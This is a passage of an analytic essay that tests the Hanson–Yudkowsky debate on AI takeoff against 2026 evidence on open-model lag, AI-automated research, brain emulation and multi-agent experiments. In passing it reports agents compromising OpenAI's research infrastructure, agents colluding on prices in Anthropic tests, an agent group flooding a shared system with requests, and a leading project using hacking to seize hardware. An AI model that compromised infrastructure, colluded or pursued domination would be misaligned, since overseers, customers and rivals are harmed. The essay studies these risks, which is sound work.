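The scorers disagreed most about insights. Yudkowsky has said that Hanson's view did not allow for something like GPT-3, a 2020 language model with a simple design and a wide range of skills. He remembered arguing in the debate that humans can design cars without a special brain region for it, but the reviewer searched the text and couldn't find that argument. The reviewer also thought that later models had improved through many small changes, as Hanson expected, while a reader thought that most of the gain came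 from one simple design and much more computing. Both descriptions seem partly right. But a single network can write software, translate and summarise contracts, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's claim that engineers would need to improve thousands of separate modules, unless training builds those modules by itself.

At least one reader thought Yudkowsky fared better in the debate as a whole. Another remarked that a prediction probably wasn't clear if people still argue after the event about how it turned out.

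### How far behind the followers are

The easiest gap to measure is between closed models, which people can use only through the developer, and open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found the day a publicly available closed model had first scored as high. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a model from the American company Anthropic had reached the same score. Kimi was still the best open model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

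This kind of lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so a single figure can mislead. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. These figures show no steady trend.

Other measurements give a similar range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at around three months in October 2025. By May 2026 the figure was four months, which on Epoch's index was about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is larger for hacking and computer security. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) compares the best open model in that field, GLM-5.3, with earlier closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives four to seven months for two slightly older open models, compared with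 six to ten months through most of 2025.

It is harder to say whether the general gap is growing. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis scores, found that the gap was widest only a month earlier, at nearly ten months with DeepSeek V3, and has since been about two to three and a half months. The two analyses use different tests and models, and someone could cite the first to argue that leaders are pulling away or the second to argue that their lead is shrinking.

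The size of the gap also depends on the test. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, even by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how far open models lag on new work. Raschka's estimate of three months may therefore be too low.

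Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared open and closed models by the length of task, in human working time, that they could complete in about half of attempts. Open models were about 4.4 months behind, but their task length was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

Followers' gains on leaders may not continue, because following is easier than leading. A follower can see which methods worked and train on the leader's answers, but it loses both advantages once it catches up. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as permanently catching up, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

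As with the two em cities, the same lag gives the leader a bigger advantage when growth is faster. At Mozilla's rate for closed models, a lead of 4.4 months lets the leader handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as those the follower can handle. If task length doubled every month, that figure would be about 21. A steady lag of four months therefore supports Hanson's view only while progress stays near its present speed.

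Progress could also come in a sudden jump. In June 2026 Epoch AI examined the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and judged it about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. It was less clear that the model was much better in practice at finding them. AI Impacts measures jumps in years of earlier progress, so seven months is quite small by its standard. The gain was also in one kind of work, and the kind of explosion Yudkowsky describes needs large gains in nearly every kind.

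Hacking is unusually relevant to control because a project could use it to seize hardware. So far, this ability has not stayed with the leaders. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

### Models that outsiders don't see

Nearly all these comparisons use models that the public can try. Raschka acknowledges that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic, for example, first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Suppose a leader finishes each model five months before releasing it, while a follower releases its own immediately. If outsiders measure a gap of three months, the true gap is eight. But the follower might also hold models back, and the true gap could then be close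 to the measured one.

A leader that planned to dominate the world would have little reason to release its best system. The winning project in Yudkowsky's scenario could do most of its improving before any public score changed. The public record is therefore much better evidence about companies that want customers than about a company or government that no longer seeks them.

More direct evidence has started to appear. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI had published its own record a month earlier. Laboratories rarely share such data, but if several of them tested their internal models on the same text and published the results at the same time, outsiders could see months before any release whether one laboratory was pulling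 away. Pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains from later training.

OpenAI shared its curve as part of a proposal that laboratories adopt the same limits on loss and other measures, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If the leaders kept to these limits and others ignored them, the gap would shrink for a reason that neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky relied on.

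### How much research AI already does

Yudkowsky's argument also depends on AI speeding up the work of making better AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often its coding agents, AI systems that work through tasks on their own, finish what researchers ask of them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

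OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. If they had learned to keep the tasks agents were bound to fail, the success rate would have risen without any improvement in the agents. The rate also varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

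Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a different measure, an estimate of how much of the company's AI research AI performs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad request, with a person supervising. Some of the ratings come from Claude itself, which is a reason for caution.

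Neither figure measures how much faster AI is improving. If agents did half of all research instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go twice as fast. If agents did 90%, it would go ten times as fast, and the remaining 10% would take up all the time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (first edition, September 2026) likewise predicted that the tasks hardest to automate would become the bottleneck, and that computing power would matter more as other obstacles went away. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents produced.

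The best estimate of the overall effect comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR released a public version of the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Rundown AI reports the main result, which is that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

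According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. But its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when models from other companies were included.

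The last figure might mean that Anthropic was speeding up more than its competitors, which is how a leader would begin to pull away. It might also be an accident of when each model came out, since the ranges overlap so much. METR didn't run a controlled experiment, and clearly defined tasks are easier to automate than deciding what to study.

Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate properly. The redactions are a small piece of evidence on leaks, because a company has little reason to hide such information unless its rivals could use it. They fit Hanson's view that useful methods spread easily, but they also show a leader trying to stop them from spreading.

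People can reasonably read these results in two ways. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some observers see the early stages of the feedback loop I. J. Good described, while others see people using better tools, as Engelbart's team did. A lasting speed-up of 1.9 would fit the second reading. The first is right only if faster research produces models that speed up research further, and if those gains outpace the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

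There are some signs of this. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI staff looked at a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate important ideas for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This matters because people were expected to keep the work of coming up with ideas. But these are employees' recollections of a few ideas, and the same employees complained about the agents' research judgment.

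The agents can also slow a leader down. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it put extra restrictions on work with Astra. Over the next week, Astra's share of computing fell by more than half, but researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models. A rival could catch up a little during such a pause, though less than the pause might suggest.

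### Whether software could improve by itself

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson try to estimate whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion through better software alone, without more chips. They measure the returns to research by r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done on AI software doubles. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient produces twice as much research on the same chips.

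The outcome then depends on whether r is above 1. The table gives the time for ten doublings of efficiency, about a thousandfold improvement, if the first doubling after full automation takes three months. The three-month figure is invented.

| Returns to research (r) | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 months | 6 years |
| 1 | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 1 month | 19 months |
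| 2 | 4 days | 10 months |

As with Yudkowsky's k, progress slows when r is below 1 and speeds up when r is above 1, at least until the software nears some limit. But researchers can estimate r from how quickly software improved in the past as research effort grew.

Forethought's later paper *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) gives a central guess for r of about 1.2, within a wide range that spans 1. It gives about a 60% chance that AI would compress more than three years of progress at recent rates into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. These estimates are partly judgments, because nobody has observed r in a laboratory where AI does all the research.

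On the middle estimate, the change is dramatic but slower than the days or weeks Yudkowsky had in mind. If a rival follows the leader's path four months behind, and the leader makes three years' progress in one year, the leader is ahead by about a year's worth of progress at today's speed. At Mozilla's rate for closed models, it could handle tasks about 4.5 times as long as its rival could. If the leader makes ten years' progress in one year, it is more than three years ahead by the same measure, and the tasks are over 150 times as long. The second lead looks far more dangerous. In both cases the rival catches up once the leader's software stops improving, unless the leader has used its advantage by then.

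In *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson also asks whether a country could come to dominate without attacking anybody. If automation makes larger economies grow faster, a small lead can widen. Suppose each country's growth rate is proportional to its own output and the leader starts 20% larger than its rival. The leader will be three times the rival's size once it has grown tenfold, and 21 times once it has grown a hundredfold.

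This is the most direct challenge to Hanson's arithmetic about small teams, since the leader begins with a large share of the world and doesn't need a secret breakthrough. But it depends on each country's growth coming from its own output. If the rival can buy the leader's machines and copy its methods, both countries' growth depends on what the two produce together, and the gap widens much less or not at all. Hanson thinks trade and leaks would have this effect, but a government could restrict both. The gap might also close later if the leader runs short of energy or land before the rival does.

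### Research first, or everything at once

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, doubt that most of the gain from AI will come from automating research. In *Most AI Value Will Come from Broad Automation, Not from R&D* (2025), they argue that research and development has contributed less to American productivity growth than people tend to assume, and less than capital accumulation has. Research jobs also require more than hard thinking, including handling equipment, managing projects and working with other people. An AI that could do all of this could do most other jobs too, so they expect AI to be at work throughout the economy by the time it can completely replace researchers.

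If they are right, a single project is less likely to win. An AI developer would become rich by selling to millions of businesses, its customers would share in the gains, and governments would have years to notice. The result would look more like the spread of industry than a sudden win by one laboratory. One country might still become dominant by automating its whole economy sooner than the others.

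Their argument is stronger for medicine or materials science than for AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers. An AI laboratory could automate much of its own work while hospitals and building sites stayed as they were. OpenAI's researchers have increased their use of agents faster than its other teams have, which is slight evidence that AI research might be automated first.

The main question is then to what extent better software can replace experiments. Erdil and Barnett expect a shortage of computing power for experiments to hold back even a very large number of AI researchers. Forethought accepts that this could happen but thinks researchers might get by with smaller or better-chosen experiments. In OpenAI's November survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. This suggests that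 computing power was somewhat harder to spare than people. But the question was hypothetical, and the answers can't show what a team would do with a million AI researchers and no new chips.

Past data may not settle the question either, because computing power and research effort have mostly grown together. A laboratory could test this by holding its computing power steady for some months while adding more and better agents. Strong evidence for Forethought's explosion would be each doubling in software efficiency arriving sooner than the last. Erdil and Barnett's view would look much more plausible if progress sped up once and then levelled off, or if output rose greatly across ordinary industries while laboratories still needed human researchers.

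Even an explosion in software wouldn't by itself show that one project would win. The leader's advantage would also have to grow as its research sped up. Yudkowsky's forecast would become much more likely if comparisons of unreleased models showed the lag behind one laboratory growing from four months to a year while AI took over that laboratory's research. Hanson's scenario requires the lag to shrink as progress speeds up. If progress became four times as fast, a four-month lag would have to fall to one month for rivals to stay as close in capability as they are now. If several laboratories automated their research at nearly the same time and copied each other's improvements within weeks, that would be good evidence that rivals could stay that close.

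## What remains of the scenario if other AI comes before emulations

AI systems now do part of their developers' research, but nobody is close to making an em. This is a problem for *The Age of Em*, which assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. Hanson inferred this from the pace of AI research at the time. In the MIT IDE interview, he described the book as an analysis of the world "if this is the first kind of cheap human level AI".

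### How confident Hanson is

In the book, Hanson expected his analysis to be a useful guide to at least 5% of future situations overall, according to the wording he later quoted, although a reviewer quotes the figure as 10%. He then raised his estimate to 80% and offered to bet on it at even odds.

The higher estimate is also for a weaker claim. Hanson predicted that soon after ems become as cheap as the median human worker, there will be a period when they earn more than some minimum share of world income, and that his book will be a useful guide to that period. He thought a share of 10% would be enough. The prediction could therefore hold even if other AI were well past halfway and did most of the world's work. But it applies only once ems become that cheap, so the bet would never be settled if nobody made them.

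Hanson begins with how old technologies survive. Asphalt carries nearly all road traffic that once ran on gravel, but people still walk, wear wool and build with wood. He thinks an old technology lasts longer when it comes in many varieties and people use it in many settings. Mental work is so varied that he expects brains to remain the better choice for some of it long after computers do the rest. The main disadvantage of human brains is that their hardware hardly improves, while computers get faster. Ems would run on the same computers as other software, so they might win back jobs that humans had lost.

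Hanson also thinks that brains are much more integrated than ordinary software. Engineers build programs from modules with limited connections between them, which makes them quicker to write but also quicker to become outdated. He concludes that, for a long time, such software could match brains at what they do best only with unrealistically large investments.

Language models weaken this argument, because one trained network can do many kinds of work without a separate hand-built module for each. The investments have also been made. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, puts current spending on AI in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and spending on brain emulation at probably a few tens of millions a year.

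Sharing hardware wouldn't make ems as cheap as other AI either. The memo notes that a brain simulation can't use the parts of an AI chip that do most of a language model's computation. It estimates that one em running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips of the kind AI developers used in 2023. The estimate is rough, and the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendix behind it. But if it is anywhere near right, the first ems would cost more than other AI for any job that other AI could do.

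### How far brain emulation has come

Hanson's ems need brain scans, models of brain cells and computers, and all three have improved since he wrote *The Age of Em*. But *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

Scientists now have complete wiring maps of small brains. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest so far, which covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly and includes over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many. The largest piece of human brain mapped at this level of detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

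The cost of mapping has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Much of the expense is for people to correct the software that traces each neuron through millions of images. If AI could make all of those corrections, the remaining cost would mostly be for microscopes and laboratory work, which the 2026 memo puts at very roughly $4 billion with a well-designed set-up. Scanning a human brain therefore looks achievable with money and better software.

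Cell models are harder to build, because a wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons but not the exact strength of each connection, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how each neuron responds. In September 2026, people shared videos of a simulated fly playing Beat Saber, a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) wrote, "We have not uploaded flies," and explained that the simulation had learned only one track and made little use of what the fly saw.

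A fly model can do surprisingly well without these details. In 2024, researchers gave every neuron in a simulated fly brain the same settings, and the model still reproduced known circuits for feeding and grooming. But Mineault notes that a fly's wiring determines much of what its brain does, while learning matters more in mammals. The fly results are therefore weaker evidence about people.

To fit better models, researchers need to record the activity of each neuron, but nobody has yet done this for 95% of the neurons in any animal's brain. The closest result covers about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain. Many such recordings capture only 1 to 30 images a second, too slow to catch every signal.

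Most current simulations also keep the strength of their connections fixed, so they can't learn. The memo argues that a human emulation of this kind might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but not longer. It would fail before finishing a typical spur's hour-long task. If engineers added learning but got the rules slightly wrong, the em might be like its original would be after years on a drug, with a different personality and different ways of learning. An employer who had hired other copies would still know what to expect from the next one. But Hanson's method relies on facts about ordinary people, which would be a poorer guide to such ems.

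Computers are further along. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a detailed simulation of an entire mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, although nobody has mapped all the wiring of a mouse cortex. Schons reports in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that researchers have also run a basic model the size of a human brain on about 14,000 graphics chips. It ran 120 times slower than real time, so an eight-hour working day would have taken 40 days.

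If one human-speed em needs 20,000 chips and the number of chips rises in proportion to speed, a kilo-em, which runs 1,000 times faster, needs 20 million. The memo uses a forecast of about 40 million such chips in the world by the end of 2026, enough for two kilo-ems. An em economy would need far cheaper hardware or much simpler brain models.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) reports an estimate of three to eight years for full emulations of a fruit fly and a zebrafish, and says a human emulation is probably a few decades away. If the cell models arrive last, as now seems likely, Hanson's reasoning implies a narrow transition that takes people by surprise, though other AI might already have changed who held power.

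### What other AI can do before then

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

The index measures whole pieces of paid work, which makes it more relevant to ems than a test of chess or school mathematics. But it covers only projects that freelancers deliver by computer, so the 41% figure doesn't mean that AI is 41% of the way to human ability. The index leaves out plumbing, nursing and most of what a manager does.

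Hanson prefers to measure AI by how much the world pays for it. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he wrote that the world pays far more for human workers than for machines, far more for machines than for computers, and far more for computers than for AI. He would start worrying about AI displacing people once its share of this income became high. AI is presumably still less than halfway by this measure, but income can mislead when prices fall quickly. If AI does ten times as much work at a tenth of the price, its income stays the same.

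Hanson's premise is about how good other AI will be when ems arrive. The share of projects that other AI could complete rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. If human emulation is a few decades away, other AI has that long to become able to complete the rest. The premise could still hold if AI progress nearly stopped or brain research became much faster. Neither seems likely, and the most obvious way to speed up brain research is to use better AI.

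The 2026 memo argues that even with superintelligent AI, people would probably need at least a year to make the first human em, because growing neurons, testing the method on mice and preparing a human brain all take time. Ems might then arrive soon after other AI, but into an economy that no longer needed them for most jobs.

### What carries over to AI agents

Some of Hanson's economics applies to AI agents more directly than it does to ems. A company needs no one's agreement to run another copy of a model, and it can spread the cost of training over all the copies. An agent that starts work on one task and stops when the task is done closely resembles a spur, except that nobody has to persuade it that ending is not death.

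The effect on human wages also carries over. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, compares three kinds of economy. Before industry, output depended mainly on land and labour, and the scarcity of land kept wages Malthusian. In the industrial economy, output depends on capital (such as buildings and equipment) and labour, and wages rose because workers became the scarce input. Korinek writes the economy after human-level AI as

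Y = A F(K, L + M),

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital, L is human labour, M is the work of computers and robots, and F describes how the inputs combine. Human and machine labour appear as a sum because Korinek assumes that machines can do anything people can. An employer would then never pay a person more than the cost of a machine that did the same work.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that human and machine labour together receive two-thirds of output, and that machines do nine times as much work as people. People then receive a tenth of that two-thirds, or just under 7% of output. If machines do 99 times as much work, the human share falls to about 0.7%.

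Hanson argues that AI of any kind would speed up growth for the same reason ems would. He writes that a typical factory now produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build, so he thinks the whole economy could double that fast.

Korinek's model depends on machines being perfect substitutes for human workers. An agent that fails at more than half of freelance projects is not a perfect substitute, and Korinek thinks robots that can do any human task are probably more than five years away. Until then, people might earn more in jobs that machines still can't do, because those jobs would limit how much the rest of the economy could produce.

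Ownership is the biggest difference from Hanson's scenario. Copied workers do a huge amount of work in both cases, but many of Hanson's workers collect their own pay. A large clan can save or invest its members' combined pay, or spend it on politics. AI agents currently have no claim to pay, so the company that owns the model collects the revenue and the agents receive only the computing power they need to run. This is much closer to Caplan's picture of docile workers with human owners.

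All the copies of one AI model resemble a clan in that they share a name and a reputation. But Hanson expected about a thousand leading clans, while only a few companies own the leading AI models. Each company also has a single board and management, so it can act as one more easily than a clan whose members each want something for themselves. It therefore matters more than it would among a thousand clans whether these companies stay close enough in ability to limit one another.

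Most of Hanson's ems fear mind-theft, because a thief could enslave or torture the stolen copy. Developers of open-weight models, by contrast, give copies away. This spreads cheap labour among many owners, though those with the most computers still get the most work done.

Hanson's predictions about em behaviour are the least likely to hold if other AI comes first. He expects ems to love, joke, form teams and retire because people do. A language model learns to produce text like ours without copying the brain that wrote it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model trained on somebody's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent an answer, whereas a true emulation would either remember or know that it didn't. Such a model might behave like a person in familiar situations but quite differently in new ones.

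Hanson's comparison of humans to retirees is also weaker here, because AI agents that own nothing and never retire would have no savings to protect. As long as people control the agents, the danger comes from the owners of the AI companies, who could do without everybody else's work.

### Two experiments with many agents

Researchers have begun to test how groups of AI agents behave when they trade or work together. In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for the right to take the next step in solving a problem. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and the agent that completes the job collects the reward. In an invented example, a planner pays 2 to start, an executor pays the planner 3 to take over, and a checker pays the executor 5 and earns a reward of 8. The planner profits by 1, the executor by 2 and the checker by 3, so even the first agent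 gains from the final success.

Agents also pay rent. Those that run out of money disappear, while rich ones produce slightly altered versions of themselves. On a set of mathematics problems, one group started at 15.9% correct and reached 57.0% in its best run, although each agent could write only short passages. The same model scored 51.9% working alone without that limit. But the group averaged only 43.9% over several runs, so the market did not reliably beat the single agent.

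The experiment shows that competition can sort copied workers into useful roles without a manager. This result supports Hanson's view that markets could organise such workers, but is weak evidence about power. All the agents ran on one fixed model and differed mainly in their instructions. The researchers set the rent and the rewards, and performance dropped when they changed these settings. The agents could not buy hardware, form alliances or change the rules.

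Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that such agents would compete at all. In one experiment, three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without a private channel still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

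Low wages in Hanson's economy depend on sellers undercutting one another. Eight clans that fixed prices together could charge as much as a single clan with no rivals. But the agents in Anthropic's experiment were copies of the company's models, and no newcomer could undercut them. Agents from rival developers might find it harder to collude.

But copies that think alike don't always cooperate. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but everyone does badly if all cheat. The agents could talk to one another, yet they all settled on the same strategy and cheated at the same moment. In another test, agents sharing a limited computer system sent it 2.4 million requests in one run, of which it accepted only 117.

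Naming one agent chief executive didn't help much either when Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a computer game together. The games were bad with or without a boss. These results suggest that a company with a million identical agents wouldn't automatically have a well-organised workforce, which fits Hanson's doubts about Shulman's superorganisms. But they come from tests of 2026 models, and some newer models in the same tests shared work much better than older ones.

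### Hanson on language models

In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an undated article that treats GPT-3 as news, Hanson still thought that ems were a bit more likely than AI based on language models to reach human level first, and that their world would contain more of what most people value. His median estimate for human-level AI was 2150. He was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years, and said he would be happy to bet on that.

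Hanson's main reason was personal experience. In 1983, impressive demonstrations persuaded him that AI was close to human ability, so he left graduate school to do AI research. He later decided that similar demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950 and that people are bad at judging how far AI still has to go. This is a good reason to distrust striking demonstrations, but a weaker reason to dismiss results on paid work, which are much closer to the economic evidence he asks for.

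In a 2023 post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson expected the next great economic transition "sometime in the next few centuries". In a February 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he discussed full human-level AI within 60 to 90 years, and why chess and routine benchmarks are poor predictors of what AI will do in the economy. The memo's author expects human-level AI decades sooner, within 20 years and probably within ten.

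By autumn 2026, most of Hanson's blog posts were about how cultures change and decay. On 25 September he published one called *Don't Other AIs*, which he begins by asking the AI model Grok 4.6 to summarise how people usually treat those they see as outsiders. The title suggests he wants people to give other kinds of AI some of the sympathy he once asked them to give ems.
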